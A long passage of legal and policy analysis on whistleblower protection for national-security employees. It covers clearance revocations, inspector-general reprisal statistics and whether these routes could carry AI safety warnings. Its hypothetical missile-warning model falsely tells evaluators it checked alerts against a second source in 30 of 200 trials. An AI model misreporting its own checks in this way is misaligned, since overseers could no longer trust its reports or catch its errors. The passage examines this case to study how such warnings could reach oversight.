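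The D.C. Circuit heard the appeal on May 14, 2026, the same day as the government's appeals over similar orders against law firms. *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a government lawyer told the court that judges could not review a president's decision to revoke a clearance, whatever the reason. That would include revoking it because of the person's race or religion, or because the person had refused to pay a $1 million bribe. This position is consistent with the constitutional reading of *Egan*, which would bar review even in those cases.

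The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*, with a docket updated in late July, still listed the case as ongoing. No appeal ruling appears to have been published since then.

In August 2026 the administration revoked the clearance of Frank Kendall, Air Force secretary under President Biden, accusing him of disclosing sensitive information about the jet from Qatar that now serves as Air Force One. Kendall denied disclosing anything classified, said he would sue and hired Zaid, according to the Associated Press' *Former Air Force Secretary says he'll sue Trump administration to restore his security clearance* (2026). His case could be harder to win than Zaid's, because an accusation of mishandling sensitive information is much closer to the kind of judgment that *Egan* protects, even if the real motive was to punish a critic.

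Most whistleblowers would gain little from a victory for Zaid, because his case depends on the government having skipped its own procedures. An agency that wants to punish an analyst can send her a letter listing security concerns, let her reply, and have a trained official sign the revocation. She would then have received the individual review that Zaid was denied, and under *Lee* a court could not ask whether the listed concerns were a pretext.

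### How a firing becomes a clearance case

An agency can therefore avoid much of the law on wrongful dismissal by acting against the clearance first. A civilian engineer at a Navy laboratory might tell an inspector general that her supervisor has faked safety tests. If the Navy fires her for poor performance, she can argue before the Board that the real reason was her report, and the Navy must prove that it would have fired her anyway. But if the Navy revokes her clearance and then removes her because her job requires one, the Board will not consider why the Navy revoked it.

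The table compares her position with that of a CIA officer, who has no access to the Board. It assumes the officer sues in Washington, where the D.C. Circuit's decisions are binding.

| What the agency does | Navy engineer | CIA officer |
|---|---|---|
| Fires the employee without touching the clearance | The Board can decide whether the firing was a reprisal, and a court can review its decision | A court can hear constitutional claims under *Webster* |
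| Revokes the clearance through the normal process, then removes the employee | The Board can check only the job's requirements, the fact of the revocation, the procedures and any possible transfer | *Lee* bars review of the reasons for the revocation |
| Revokes the clearance without any process | The Board can consider the missing procedures | A court may hear the claim if the D.C. Circuit agrees with Ali |

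A recent case shows how much easier it is to challenge a firing than a clearance decision. In July 2026 the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and neighboring states, heard from intelligence officers who had lost their jobs because of diversity and accessibility assignments. Law360's *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal* reported that a divided panel upheld an order requiring the CIA and the DNI's office to let them appeal their terminations. The ruling did not give the officers their jobs back, but the agencies had to reconsider. The agencies would have had *Egan* as a defense if they had revoked the officers' clearances instead.

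Agencies sometimes act against a whistleblower's clearance in good faith. Someone who reports misconduct may also have unpaid debts or an undisclosed foreign contact, and an agency cannot ignore a real risk because the person has filed a complaint. *Egan* makes it difficult for anyone outside the executive branch to tell these cases from reprisals, because courts will not examine the agency's explanation.

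### The internal appeal

Section 3341(j) lets an inspector general examine the motive for a clearance decision, which a court generally cannot do. The Navy engineer would use the same appeal as Ellen, the NGA analyst, first inside her agency and then to the DNI.

The inspector general can interview the security officer, compare the engineer's case with those of colleagues and read classified files. This weakens the argument that nobody outside a security office can review its decisions. Congress and two presidents have trusted inspectors general, who are not clearance adjudicators, to tell a genuine security concern from a pretext. But inspectors general work within the executive branch, so their reviews do not raise the same constitutional objection as a judge's would.

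If the agency's head and the DNI both reject good evidence of reprisal, though, nobody else can order a remedy. The ban in section 3341(j) is also aimed at agency officials with authority over clearances. How it would apply to a list of names chosen by a president is uncertain, as with the 37 current and former national security officials whose clearances Trump revoked in August 2025. An official who carried out such an order could say that the president had made the decision.

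### Long suspensions at the Justice Department

An agency can keep someone from working by suspending their clearance without revoking it. The suspension can usually last up to a year before the employee can appeal. In May 2024 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that the department's rules did not give employees the protection they should have had after that year ended.

The department's policy let employees bring a reprisal claim to the inspector general after the department denied or revoked their clearance. It did not let them do so when a suspension lasted more than a year, although the statute required that too. A suspended employee could therefore wait indefinitely for a final decision that would allow an appeal.

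The problem was worst at the FBI, where every job requires a clearance. The Bureau normally suspended people without pay when it suspended their clearances. In cases where the suspension had lasted at least six months, the security process averaged about a year and a half. The inspector general warned that officials could use such a long unpaid suspension to pressure an employee into resigning.

An agent on unpaid suspension is still technically an FBI employee, so the Bureau could argue that it had met its duty under section 3341 to keep her employed during an appeal where practicable. But few people can go 18 months without a salary, and an agent who resigned to work elsewhere would lose the job the provision was meant to protect. The department agreed to change its rules as the inspector general recommended, including by giving employees a way to challenge suspensions of more than a year.

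The report did not find that the FBI generally used suspensions to punish whistleblowers. An 18-month investigation may reflect a backlog or a complicated case. But an employee who cannot pay her rent may resign in the tenth month, before anyone has examined the agency's motive, and the agency then never has to justify revoking her clearance.

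## How often reprisal is found, and what the figures mean

The usual measure of how often reprisal is found is the substantiation rate, the share of claims that end in a finding of reprisal. In the year to September 2025, the Defense Department's inspector general completed 20 reprisal investigations and found reprisal in 3 of them, or 15 percent. Those 3 cases were probably less than 1 percent of the complaints that reached the department's hotline. The statistics don't include employees who resign before anyone examines the agency's motives.

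### One year, several rates

Take an imaginary inspector general who receives 400 reprisal complaints in a year, opens 40 investigations, completes 25 and finds reprisal in 5.

| Denominator | Calculation | Substantiation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints received | 5 of 400 | 1.25 percent |
| Investigations opened | 5 of 40 | 12.5 percent |
| Investigations completed | 5 of 25 | 20 percent |

The rate per complaint is the most relevant one for an employee deciding whether to file, since most complaints never get a full investigation. The rate per completed investigation measures how often investigators find reprisal in complaints that passed the first screening. The rate per investigation opened is harder to interpret because some of those investigations are unfinished.

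Another problem with the rate is that many of the five findings would come from complaints filed a year or two earlier. If complaints doubled to 800 this year, the rate of findings per complaint would halve, even if investigators decided every case exactly as before.

The actual counts for fiscal 2025 come from two half-yearly reports, DoD OIG (2025) and DoD OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026). Both reports list reprisal separately from restriction, which means stopping a service member from lawfully communicating with Congress or an inspector general.

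| | October 2024 to March 2025 | April to September 2025 | Full year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reprisal investigations completed | 11 | 9 | 20 |
| Reprisal found | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Restriction investigations completed | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Restriction found | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The nearest figure for complaints is in a fact sheet from DoW OIG (2026), the same office under the administration's new name for the department, the Department of War. The hotline referred 9,609 cases for action, and 15 percent of the allegations concerned reprisal or restriction. That suggests about 1,400 complaints, so the year's six findings would be roughly 0.4 percent of that total. The estimate is loose because one case can contain several allegations and the fact sheet may cover slightly different months.

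The estimate also understates a complainant's chances because the six findings exclude those of other inspectors general in the department, such as the Army's, who handle many of these complaints. In fiscal 2021 the Defense inspector general closed 23 investigations of its own but completed oversight reviews of 857 cases, according to Whistleblower Network News' *DoD OIG Releases FY 2021 Whistleblower Program Data*.

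The rate also excludes settlements, which do not count as findings of reprisal even if the employee gets her job back or a transfer she wanted. The fact sheet lists 54 reprisal settlements through the office's mediation program, about twice the number of reprisal and restriction investigations the office completed in fiscal 2025.

### Service members, civilians, contractors and clearances

The half-yearly reports do not break down the 20 reprisal investigations by type of complainant, so they give no separate rate for contractors or civilians. One of the three findings concerned the contractor Honeywell, and another a support squadron at Hanscom Air Force Base in Massachusetts. The third, reported in DoD OIG's *Whistleblower Reprisal Investigation* (2024), was that an official at the Navy Cyberwarfare Development Group had recommended revoking the complainant's access to classified information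 as a reprisal.

The reports describe 11 of the unsuccessful cases in more detail because the accused officials were senior. Nine of those complainants were service members and two were civil servants. All six restriction cases involved service members, since the ban on restriction protects only them.

The inspector general rejected another clearance claim, from a person who had made disclosures about unidentified anomalous phenomena, the government's term for UFOs. *DoD IG Releases Final UAP Whistleblower Reprisal Report*, an article on The Black Vault, a website that publishes government records, reports that investigators concluded the disclosures were not the reason for the clearance decision. The file, which DoD OIG (2026) released after a public records request, includes messages in which clearance staff questioned what the person had done that counted as whistleblowing. Officials who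 did not think of the complainant as a whistleblower had less reason to retaliate, but the messages also suggest that they may not have recognized a protected disclosure.

For October 2025 to March 2026, DoW OIG's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2026) reports a combined total of 15 completed investigations into reprisal, restriction and misconduct by senior officials, compared with 16 in the previous six months. The changes Hegseth announced in September 2025 had no visible effect on this total, but most of the cases probably began before then.

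Military and contractor reprisal investigations took an average of 394 days in 2017 and 541 days in 2018, according to a GAO review summarized by Whistleblower Network News. About 85 percent of all the office's investigations missed their time goals.

### What happens after a finding

A finding of reprisal does not guarantee a remedy or a punishment. In fiscal 2025, DoD OIG and the services reported what happened after eight earlier findings, seven of reprisal and one of restriction.

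- The Army Cyber Command gave an employee full back pay, about $66,000 for attorney fees and about $238,000 in damages. It also removed the record of his dismissal and a 2019 appraisal, restored his leave and gave him an award for his service.
- The Army Reserve and the Air Force Reserve each reprimanded an official.
- The Navy took no action in the clearance case, because the complainant had already been made whole and the official had retired.
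- The Army closed the restriction case, which concerned a Georgia National Guard unit, without acting against the official.
- Three cases were still open in September 2025, including the Honeywell case. One of them was waiting on a lawsuit.

The Army Cyber Command case shows that a remedy can be thorough but late. The inspector general published the finding in January 2024, and the Army reported the remedy in February 2025.

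### The ICIG's six investigations

The most recent figures from the Intelligence Community Inspector General (ICIG) cover six reprisal investigations completed between October 2025 and March 2026. The ICIG found five complaints unsubstantiated and one partly substantiated. In the partly substantiated case, an employee of the DNI's office alleged that the office had failed to pay for some work and had twice denied a promotion. The ICIG's summary counts that case as unsubstantiated. The substantiation rate is one in six if partial findings are included and zero otherwise.

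Five of the six complainants were employees and one was a contractor. Four worked at the DNI's office and two at the CIA. The sample is much too small to show whether contractors do worse than employees.

In the same six months, the ICIG received seven urgent-concern complaints and had found none of them both urgent and credible. It decided that three did not meet the definition of an urgent concern. Two complainants were ineligible, one withdrew, and one complaint was still pending. The ICIG rejected one of the three partly because the complainant lacked firsthand knowledge of officials' intent. It later received evidence that had not been available during the 14-day review and said it might look further. The short deadline gets complaints to Congress quickly, but it can lead the ICIG to reject a complaint before the evidence arrives.

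### One success in 190 cases

The best-known statistic about intelligence whistleblowers comes from a review that the ICIG's office never released. In February 2018, The Daily Beast's *U.S. Intelligence Shuts Down Damning Report on Whistleblower Retaliation* reported that the office had spent six months examining 190 cases of alleged reprisal at six agencies. The agencies had sided with the whistleblower in one of those cases, which took 742 days. Wayne Stone, then the office's acting head, stopped the nearly complete review in April 2017 after learning that one of the inspectors was a whistleblower with a case in progress.

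Stone had a legitimate concern about a conflict of interest, since an inspector with his own claim might read other people's files too sympathetically. But Stone could have preserved six months of work by reassigning the inspector and having someone else recheck the files.

*National Security Whistleblowers*, an article on the advocacy site Whistleblower Network News, reports that the six agencies investigated only 61 of the 190 complaints they received between 2010 and 2016. Of those 61, they rejected 57 and upheld one. The other three were presumably still open or ended some other way.

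The success rate was therefore 0.5 percent of complaints, 1.6 percent of investigations, and 1.7 percent of the 58 investigations with a known result. The "one in 190" that critics quote is an accurate count, but it reflects screening as much as investigators' judgment, because the agencies never investigated 129 of the complaints.

These numbers come from press accounts of an unpublished draft, and later retellings have introduced errors. NTD's *Ukraine Complaint Is an Anomaly in a System That Repeatedly Failed Whistleblowers* gives 742 days as the average length of a case, but The Daily Beast gives it as the length of the one successful case. NTD also reports that a former employee of the ICIG's office who worked on the review confirmed that it existed. According to an internal email released by NRO (2019), the successful case was at the DIA.

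The count also covers only what the agencies decided. It would not show a case that an external review panel later reversed.

### GAO's reviews of the Defense inspector general

GAO (2012) examined how Defense investigators reached their results in military reprisal cases closed between fiscal 2006 and the first half of fiscal 2011. Success rates alone cannot show this. GAO separated the cases that investigators had substantiated from those they had rejected and those they had not fully investigated. The distinction matters because a complaint that nobody investigated has not been shown to be false.

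*Pentagon Watchdogs Rarely Side with Military Whistleblowers*, an article by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), reported that the inspector general's office sided with military complainants less than 10 percent of the time in fiscal 2011. POGO hoped that more investigators and new policies would raise the rate.

The office's records made the rate hard to check. Each file had a code showing whether the case had been fully investigated. According to POGO's *Letter to Pentagon Watchdog To Address Internal Misconduct*, managers told staff in September 2013 to stop other work and add missing records to closed cases. They gave a similar order for the fiscal 2013 files after Congress asked GAO for another review. If investigators added documents just before an audit, even for honest reasons, GAO would have had difficulty telling what they had known when they closed the case.

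GAO's later review of civilian and contractor cases found that the office had several processes to keep investigations independent and thorough, but that some had weaknesses. The office measured the speed of its investigations but not their quality. It also had not fully met its duty to oversee reprisal cases handled by the Defense intelligence agencies. GAO's 2020 review of the intelligence inspectors general raised similar concerns.

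### Comparing the rates with the civil service

Ordinary federal employees are the natural comparison because they can take a reprisal claim to the Office of Special Counsel and then to the Merit Systems Protection Board. *Testimony of POGO's Mandy Smithberger on Oversight of Department of Defense* reports that the Defense inspector general investigated civilian reprisal complaints at about half the Special Counsel's rate. It also reports that the inspector general had substantiated only 7 of more than 1,300 civilian and contractor complaints, or about 0.5 percent.

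Her comparison is limited because it covers how often each office investigates, not how often it finds reprisal, and because the two offices receive different cases. POGO's *Watchdog Finds Majority of Pentagon Whistleblowers Out of Luck* reports that the Defense inspector general dismissed 91 percent of civilian and contractor complaints without investigation between fiscal 2013 and 2015. But the office usually directs ordinary Defense civilians to the Special Counsel. If it sends 60 of 100 complainants there, those 60 count as dismissals even though another agency may take their cases.

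The Defense inspector general may keep complaints that involve senior officials, classification or intelligence, which are likely to be harder to investigate than a dispute at a supply depot. A comparison with Board decisions would be even less exact, because an employee can take her case to the Board after the Special Counsel drops it, and the Board decides after a hearing. A fair test would compare results across the systems for similar claims, such as demotions that followed reports of contract fraud.

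### Are most claims weak?

Many complaints are probably weak. Filing is easy, and an employee who gets a bad appraisal soon after reporting a problem may sincerely believe the two are connected, even if the supervisor never knew about the report. If weak claims explain why reprisal is rarely found, outsiders who re-examined the rejected cases would usually agree with the original decision, and independent investigators would also rarely find reprisal.

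Different offices with different investigators reached similar rates, which gives this explanation some support. The intelligence agencies upheld 0.5 percent of complaints between 2010 and 2016, and the rough Defense estimate for 2025 is 0.4 percent. But the Defense estimate leaves out the services' own findings, so the true rates may be further apart.

The early dismissals are not strong evidence that the complaints lacked merit. According to Smithberger, the Defense inspector general responded to GAO's 2012 criticism of delays by automatically closing cases if the complainant did not supply more information within 10 days. An employee whose evidence sits in a classified system, or who is deployed at sea, could miss that deadline despite having a strong case. Closing the case would make the claim look weaker than it was, while making the office appear faster.

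### Do the proof rules favor the agency?

An agency needs less evidence to defend a clearance action than a personnel action. If the proof rules were lowering the rate at which reprisal is found, clearance claims should succeed less often than personnel claims. The published results include too few clearance cases to test this.

Restriction cases offer a better test because someone alleging restriction does not have to prove why an officer acted, only that the officer's words or orders would have stopped a reasonable service member from contacting Congress or an inspector general. In one case, a Navy captain's letter was enough to prove the violation because it told a lieutenant commander not to communicate with "other entities" and made no exception for Congress or an inspector general.

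DoD OIG upheld three of six restriction claims in fiscal 2025, compared with three of 20 reprisal claims. The gap is consistent with reprisal claims being upheld less often because motive is hard to prove, but the numbers are small. If both kinds of claim were equally likely to be upheld, restriction claims would still make up at least three of the six upheld about one time in nine.

### Are investigators the problem?

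If investigators lack independence or skill, outside reviewers would probably reverse many of their decisions. The 2016 panel interviewed witnesses itself before ruling against the NSA's inspector general, which suggests that a more thorough inquiry can change the result. But one disputed case cannot show how often investigators are wrong.

Access to evidence is a more current concern. The Intelligence Community Inspector General reported "substantive delays" in getting information from intelligence agencies in the six months to March 2026. The office cannot directly search most records outside the DNI's office, so it must often ask for help from units whose leaders may be under investigation. An official who retaliated could influence which emails the investigators see. The Defense inspector general, by contrast, reported no interference and no refusals to provide records in fiscal 2025.

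The intelligence agencies' record looks worse if one counts only completed investigations. Of the 58 in the 2010–2016 review, one ended in a finding of reprisal. At the Defense inspector general's 15 percent rate, eight or nine would have. Screening could explain part of the gap, because the intelligence agencies investigated about a third of their complaints, while the Defense office investigates a much smaller share and so may investigate only the strongest. The two rates also come from different periods.

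Weak claims probably account for most rejections, because there are so many complaints. But because records are poor and access is limited, a rejection is weak evidence that no reprisal occurred. Having outsiders re-examine a random sample of rejected cases would be the most useful check. The cases in which people request an external panel are a poor substitute for that sample, because only those with the time and determination to continue make such requests.

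### People who never complain

No substantiation rate includes employees who kept quiet because they feared reprisal. If half of an agency's potential whistleblowers stay silent after a frightening case, complaints will fall. The rate may rise if only people with overwhelming evidence still come forward.

Complaints to the ICIG have risen. The office opened 318 complaints of all kinds between October 2025 and March 2026, up from 169 in the same months a year earlier and 116 in the first half of fiscal 2023. The increase is evidence against a general collapse in reporting. But 101 of the 318 came from members of the public and 111 from the DNI's office. Only 14 came from the CIA and 17 from the NSA, although people at both agencies can also go to their own inspectors general.

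Retaliation cases have increased at some civilian agencies too. NOTUS's *Inspectors General Are Seeing More Whistleblower Retaliation Cases Under Trump* reported that the Energy Department's inspector general opened 45 retaliation investigations in fiscal 2025, up from 5 the year before. At the Environmental Protection Agency, retaliation calls referred from the hotline rose from 9 to 58. The increases could mean that there were more reprisals or that more people were willing to report them.

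An anonymous survey could distinguish between these possibilities by asking staff whether they had seen wrongdoing, whether they had reported it and, if not, why. In the smallest secret programs, the survey would have to combine answers from several units to keep respondents anonymous.

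## Could these routes carry an AI safety warning?

Whistleblowers could use the existing channels to warn about some dangers of an AI system in a classified project, but the channels are better suited to reports of misconduct than to reports of risk. An analyst who can prove that a manager misled Congress about a model's tests has a strong case. A researcher who finds that a model misleads its evaluators has a weaker case if nobody has broken a rule. An engineer who thinks the whole project is too dangerous has almost no case.

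Anyone who relies on the channels for such warnings is assuming five things:

1. The warning fits a category in whistleblower law, such as lawbreaking, mismanagement or a specific danger to the public.
2. The person giving it works under a law that provides a route and forbids reprisal.
3. Someone on that route may see the details and can judge them.
4. The warning arrives before the decision it is meant to affect.
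5. The person can afford to send it.

If any of these is false, the warning may have no effect. A report can meet every legal requirement and still reach an inspector general who cannot tell whether it is correct.

### Four warnings from one project

Suppose an intelligence agency is testing an AI model that reads intelligence on foreign missile forces and alerts commanders to signs of an attack. Several people on the project have something to report.

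- An analyst has the log of the model's false-alarm test. The model raised nine false alarms in 60 exercises, and the limit was one. The program manager has told the House intelligence committee that it passed.
- A researcher has compared the model's reports to its evaluators with the record of what it did. In 30 of 200 trials, the model reported checking an alert against a second source when it had not. No rule sets a limit on this. Her managers have read her results, accepted the risk and decided to deploy the model in six weeks.
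- Two programmers have an order from a deputy director to make the model search the intelligence for news that affects his investments and send it to him.
- An engineer believes that no AI model should play any part in warning of a nuclear attack. She has no test results or records to support her view.

### The false test result and the private order

The analyst has the easiest case. Her report is an urgent concern because it shows a false statement to Congress on a material fact about an intelligence activity. It is probably also evidence of lawbreaking, since knowingly lying to Congress can be a crime. She does not have to explain why the model fails or show that it will hurt anyone. An inspector general can compare the log with the manager's testimony and see that they don't match.

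The manager might say he misread the log, and an honest mistake may not count as a false statement. But the analyst could also report that the manager gave Congress a test result without checking it, which is evidence of mismanagement.

The deputy director's order to the programmers is a plain abuse of authority, and searching intelligence for investment tips almost certainly breaks the agency's rules. The law would treat the order the same way if it had gone to a human assistant, but using a model leaves fewer witnesses. Once the programmers have altered the model, it can run the searches for years without involving anyone else, so these two may be the only people who can ever report them, which also makes them easy to identify. The programmers would be safer reporting the order before they refuse it, because section 3234 does not expressly protect a refusal.

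### The model that misleads its evaluators

The researcher has to rely on danger or mismanagement, because her managers have not clearly broken a rule.

Her evidence of danger is good on two of the three *Chambers* factors. A false warning of nuclear attack could have terrible consequences, and the agency will start using the model in six weeks. Her evidence is weaker on the third factor, likelihood, because she has measured how often the model gives evaluators a false report (15 percent of the time) but not how often a false report would lead to a disaster. Vaughn Standley's warning about a nuclear detection sensor failed because it lacked that kind of evidence.

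She could narrow the gap by tracing what the error led to. If four of the 30 alerts were false and officers in an exercise acted on one of them, she could report how the error affects decisions, how often it occurred and when officers acted on it. Her report would then be more like the protected warning about a reactor's cooling system than a general worry about nuclear safety.

The danger must also be to public health or safety. If the same model sorted personnel files, its false reports might trouble an AI researcher just as much, but she would struggle to name anyone they put at risk. She would need to show mismanagement instead.

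Section 3234 protects disclosures of ordinary mismanagement, which helps her at an intelligence agency. Even so, managers who read her results, ordered more tests and had an officer check every alert made a debatable choice in accepting the risk. She would have a much better claim against managers who still cite the original evaluation as proof that the model is safe when they know the model can defeat that test. It would help her to report the broken test and leave out her view that the agency should not have accepted the risk.

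The same advice applies to an urgent concern, which can be a serious deficiency but not a difference of opinion about policy. An evaluation that cannot detect false reports is a deficiency, but a disagreement about whether to deploy the model anyway looks more like a policy difference.

She may also be able to cite the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June. It requires national security agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is designed to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. People cannot easily monitor a model that gives false accounts of its own checks.

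The agency could reply that the memorandum sets a design goal and lets officials decide how much control is enough. It is also unclear whether a presidential memorandum counts as a "law, rule, or regulation" under section 3234. The memorandum creates no rights enforceable in court, but this is a weaker objection, because an employee can report a broken rule without having a right to enforce it.

### The objection to the whole project

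The engineer's complaint is a policy disagreement. The content test depends on what an employee has evidence of, and she has only an opinion about how governments should use AI. Her complaint is still a policy disagreement even if she is right and the danger she fears is far greater than a deputy director's insider trading.

She could turn part of her objection into a protected disclosure by reporting a specific fact that supports it. If agency rules require a risk assessment before deployment and nobody has done one, she can report the missing assessment. If an earlier version of the model raised a false alarm during a real crisis, she can report that. Either report would give the inspector general something to investigate, even if she still cares most about the larger question.

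If she were an Air Force captain instead of a civilian, military law would also protect a letter to her senator arguing that AI should not be used in nuclear warning, as long as she left out everything classified. Because of that restriction, the senator would learn nothing about the project.

### The same warnings in three workplaces

The Defense Department could run the same project in an office outside the intelligence agencies, or an AI company could build the model under a classified contract. The table shows how well each warning would fit the law.

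| Warning | Intelligence agency | Defense office outside the intelligence agencies | AI company's staff on a classified contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| False test result given to Congress | Strong: urgent concern and probable lawbreaking | Strong if the manager knew it was false | Strong |
| Order to serve an official's private ends | Strong: abuse of authority | Strong: abuse of authority | Strong |
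| Model that misleads evaluators | Arguable: mismanagement or specific danger | Harder: gross mismanagement or specific danger | Arguable, depending on the customer |
| Objection to the whole project | Weak | Weak, except for a service member's lawful letter to Congress | Weak |

The researcher would have a weaker argument in the Defense office, because civil-service law protects reports of mismanagement only if they concern gross mismanagement. Her managers read her findings before deciding, and reasonable people could probably debate their choice, so she would have to rely almost entirely on the argument that she was reporting a danger.

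She would also lose the urgent-concern route if the office's work was not an intelligence activity. The Defense Department's inspector general could take her report, but no statute would require anyone to forward it to Congress within three weeks. But she would have better job protection. If the office fired her, she could take the case to the Merit Systems Protection Board, unless the office had revoked her clearance first.

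For company staff, the applicable reprisal law depends mainly on the customer, because contracts with the named intelligence agencies are covered by different laws from most other Defense contracts. It is less clear which law, if any, would protect a colleague who finds the same flaw while working only on the commercial version of the model.

### The rules that the White House rescinded

For about 20 months, the government had rules written specifically for employees who were worried about AI. They were in the framework that accompanied President Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) had three provisions that could have helped the researcher:

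- Before using AI in ways that the framework classed as high-impact, an agency needed processes and protections for staff to report unsafe, anomalous, inappropriate or prohibited uses.
- Each agency had to have officials overseeing its use of AI. The framework listed tasks to consider giving them, such as making sure that the agency had adequate procedures for complaints, including anonymous ones when appropriate, and working confidentially so that staff could speak without fear of reprisal.
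- Agencies had to update their whistleblower protections, as appropriate, to clarify how they applied to AI. Everyone who used AI for military or intelligence purposes was to be able to report concerns about harm to safety, privacy or civil liberties.

The word "anomalous" would have suited the researcher's finding well. She could have reported it without first deciding whether it was mismanagement.

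The framework let an agency's chief AI officer waive the staff-reporting requirement for a particular system for up to a year, and then renew the waiver. It also directed complaints to oversight officials such as privacy and civil liberties officers, who are not on section 3234's list of recipients unless the DNI or the agency head designates them. An employee who followed the AI rules exactly could therefore have made a report that the ban on reprisal did not clearly cover.

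NSPM-11 rescinded the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance", so the framework is no longer in force. The new memorandum has no clause on reports by staff. It orders a replacement policy with "reporting requirements" but does not specify whether these include employees' warnings or only agencies' reports to their superiors. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, an article by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, criticizes the White House for not replacing detailed safeguards with a comparable framework.

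EPIC's criticism is fair on the level of detail. The new memorandum still bars unlawful surveillance and holds commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting civil liberties. But a general duty gives an employee less to cite than a list of banned uses does. The whistleblower statutes are unchanged, because a president cannot repeal them by memorandum.

The engineer may have lost more than the researcher. The 2024 framework prohibited agencies from using AI to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to informing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Under that rule, she could have reported a violation if the plan was to send the model's alerts up the chain without anyone checking them. Unless another rule forbids the plan, her report would now be closer to an opinion.

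### Testing standards in the 2026 defense act

Congress has given agencies more duties to test AI, but these are not a route for warnings. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) summarizes the main duties.

Section 1533 directs the Secretary of Defense to set up a team to write a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, including standards for performance, testing and security. Section 1512 requires a security policy for the department's AI systems that addresses risks such as poisoned training data and jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards). For the intelligence agencies, section 6603 calls for testing standards that cover safety, lawfulness and trustworthiness in common uses of AI.

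The summary describes no reporting channel for staff in any of these sections, but the standards could help a whistleblower indirectly. If the new Defense framework required evaluators to compare a model's reports with its logs, a manager who skipped that step would have broken a rule. It would be easier for the researcher to show that violation than to show that there was a danger.

### What S. 4615 would add

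The AI title of S. 4615, the Senate Intelligence Committee's pending bill, would give Congress more information about how intelligence agencies use AI. It would not create a new way for employees to report problems, but one section could make the existing routes more useful.

Section 705 would require the DNI to send the intelligence committees a classified report on novel uses of AI that agencies are considering for the coming year. The first would be due 90 days after the bill became law, and others would follow every 180 days until October 2032. Each report would have to describe the risks and advantages the agencies had assessed, the tests they had done, and any they still needed to do.

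This could help the researcher a great deal. If the DNI's report listed the missile-warning model's tests but left out her finding, she could argue that someone had willfully withheld a material fact from Congress, which counts as an urgent concern. Her managers could no longer accept the risk quietly, because they would have to either tell the committees about it or leave it out of a document that she might be able to compare with her own results. The report would be classified, however, so she would need access to it.

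Section 703 would help less than its wording suggests. It would require a process for tracking AI incidents, but only those that compromise a system's "confidentiality, integrity, or availability". These are computer security terms, and they fit a case where a hacker alters a model better than one where a model gives false reports after ordinary training. The section would also lead to policies on logging the actions of AI agents and detecting unexpected behavior. But its definition of an agent leaves out systems that only advise a human operator, which might exclude the missile-warning model.

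Section 702 covers AI in intelligence used for lethal targeting. The DNI would have to review the relevant policies within 60 days and the workflows within 90. A report to the intelligence committees would describe how much autonomy each tool has and whether a person must review its output. An employee who knew that officers routinely skipped that review could show the committees that the report was wrong.

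### A reporting program for the Defense Department

A House proposal comes much closer to what the researcher needs. Section 1501 of the May 2026 subcommittee draft of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would create a Defense Department program to report, track, analyze and remedy AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed For DOD* (2026), a covered incident would include an AI system that causes or could foreseeably cause unintended harm, or that operates outside its approved guardrails. A covered vulnerability would include a systemic issue that could create safety risks. The researcher's finding fits these definitions, so she could report it before anything went wrong and would not have to argue that it showed mismanagement.

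The department would also have to create a process for protected disclosures by service members, civilian employees, contractors and subcontractors, with procedures for handling classified information. But Wiley Rein points out that the protection for contractors is limited, because someone who reports in good faith would be protected only from adverse contract action taken "on the basis of that report alone". A contractor that lost its work partly because of a report and partly because of its prices might not be protected. The existing reprisal laws require only that a disclosure be a contributing factor.

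The firm also warns that contractors might hesitate to show the government unfinished models if every weakness could become a report. That would be a real loss, since early access lets the government find problems sooner. The loss would be smaller if the department used reports to guide repairs, as the draft's emphasis on non-punitive reporting suggests it should.

The program is still a proposal. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) describes versions of the defense bill that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed by mid-October. A section in a subcommittee's draft can change or disappear before a bill becomes law. Even if this one survived, employees' reports would go to an official chosen by the Secretary of Defense, so an employee who wanted Congress to know would still need another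 route.

### Who could judge the warning

A recipient needs access to the project and enough knowledge of AI to assess the complaint. Access may be the harder problem in Congress. The missile-warning model combines intelligence with military operations, so part of it could belong to a program that the intelligence committees oversee and part to one that only the armed services committees know about.

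The Senate Intelligence Committee complained in August 2026 that barriers between military and intelligence special access programs impede its oversight. It was discussing space programs, but an AI project that spanned military and intelligence programs could run into the same barriers. The committee valued one-time read-ins, which give its members access to a particular military program. A read-in would let them hear the researcher's full account, but she could not arrange one herself.

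An inspector general has a better chance of seeing the details, unless the DNI or the Secretary of Defense uses the power to halt an inquiry. But the inspector general has only 14 days to decide whether an urgent concern appears credible. Checking the analyst's log takes an afternoon, but repeating the researcher's 200 trials could require specialized computers, a copy of the model and people who know how to test it.

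Inspectors general can hire experts, but getting an outside specialist into a special access program could easily take longer than 14 days. Government specialists may already have access, though some may have approved the model. The Senate Intelligence Committee has suggested faster clearances or one-time read-ins for leading AI researchers so they can help counter foreign threats. The same approach could give inspectors general a pool of independent experts, although the committee did not propose that use.

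The inspector general has two weeks to decide whether the complaint appears credible and doesn't have to settle the scientific question. Investigators can check whether the researcher is qualified, whether her logs are genuine, and whether her managers received the results. If she has described her method clearly, they can also ask a second evaluator to repeat ten trials instead of 200. These checks should be enough to decide whether Congress ought to hear from her.

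### What a delay costs

AI is improving quickly enough that a delay can change what a warning is about. In November 2026, the evaluation group METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

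On that trend, task length grows by a factor of 2 raised to the power of the delay in days divided by 110.

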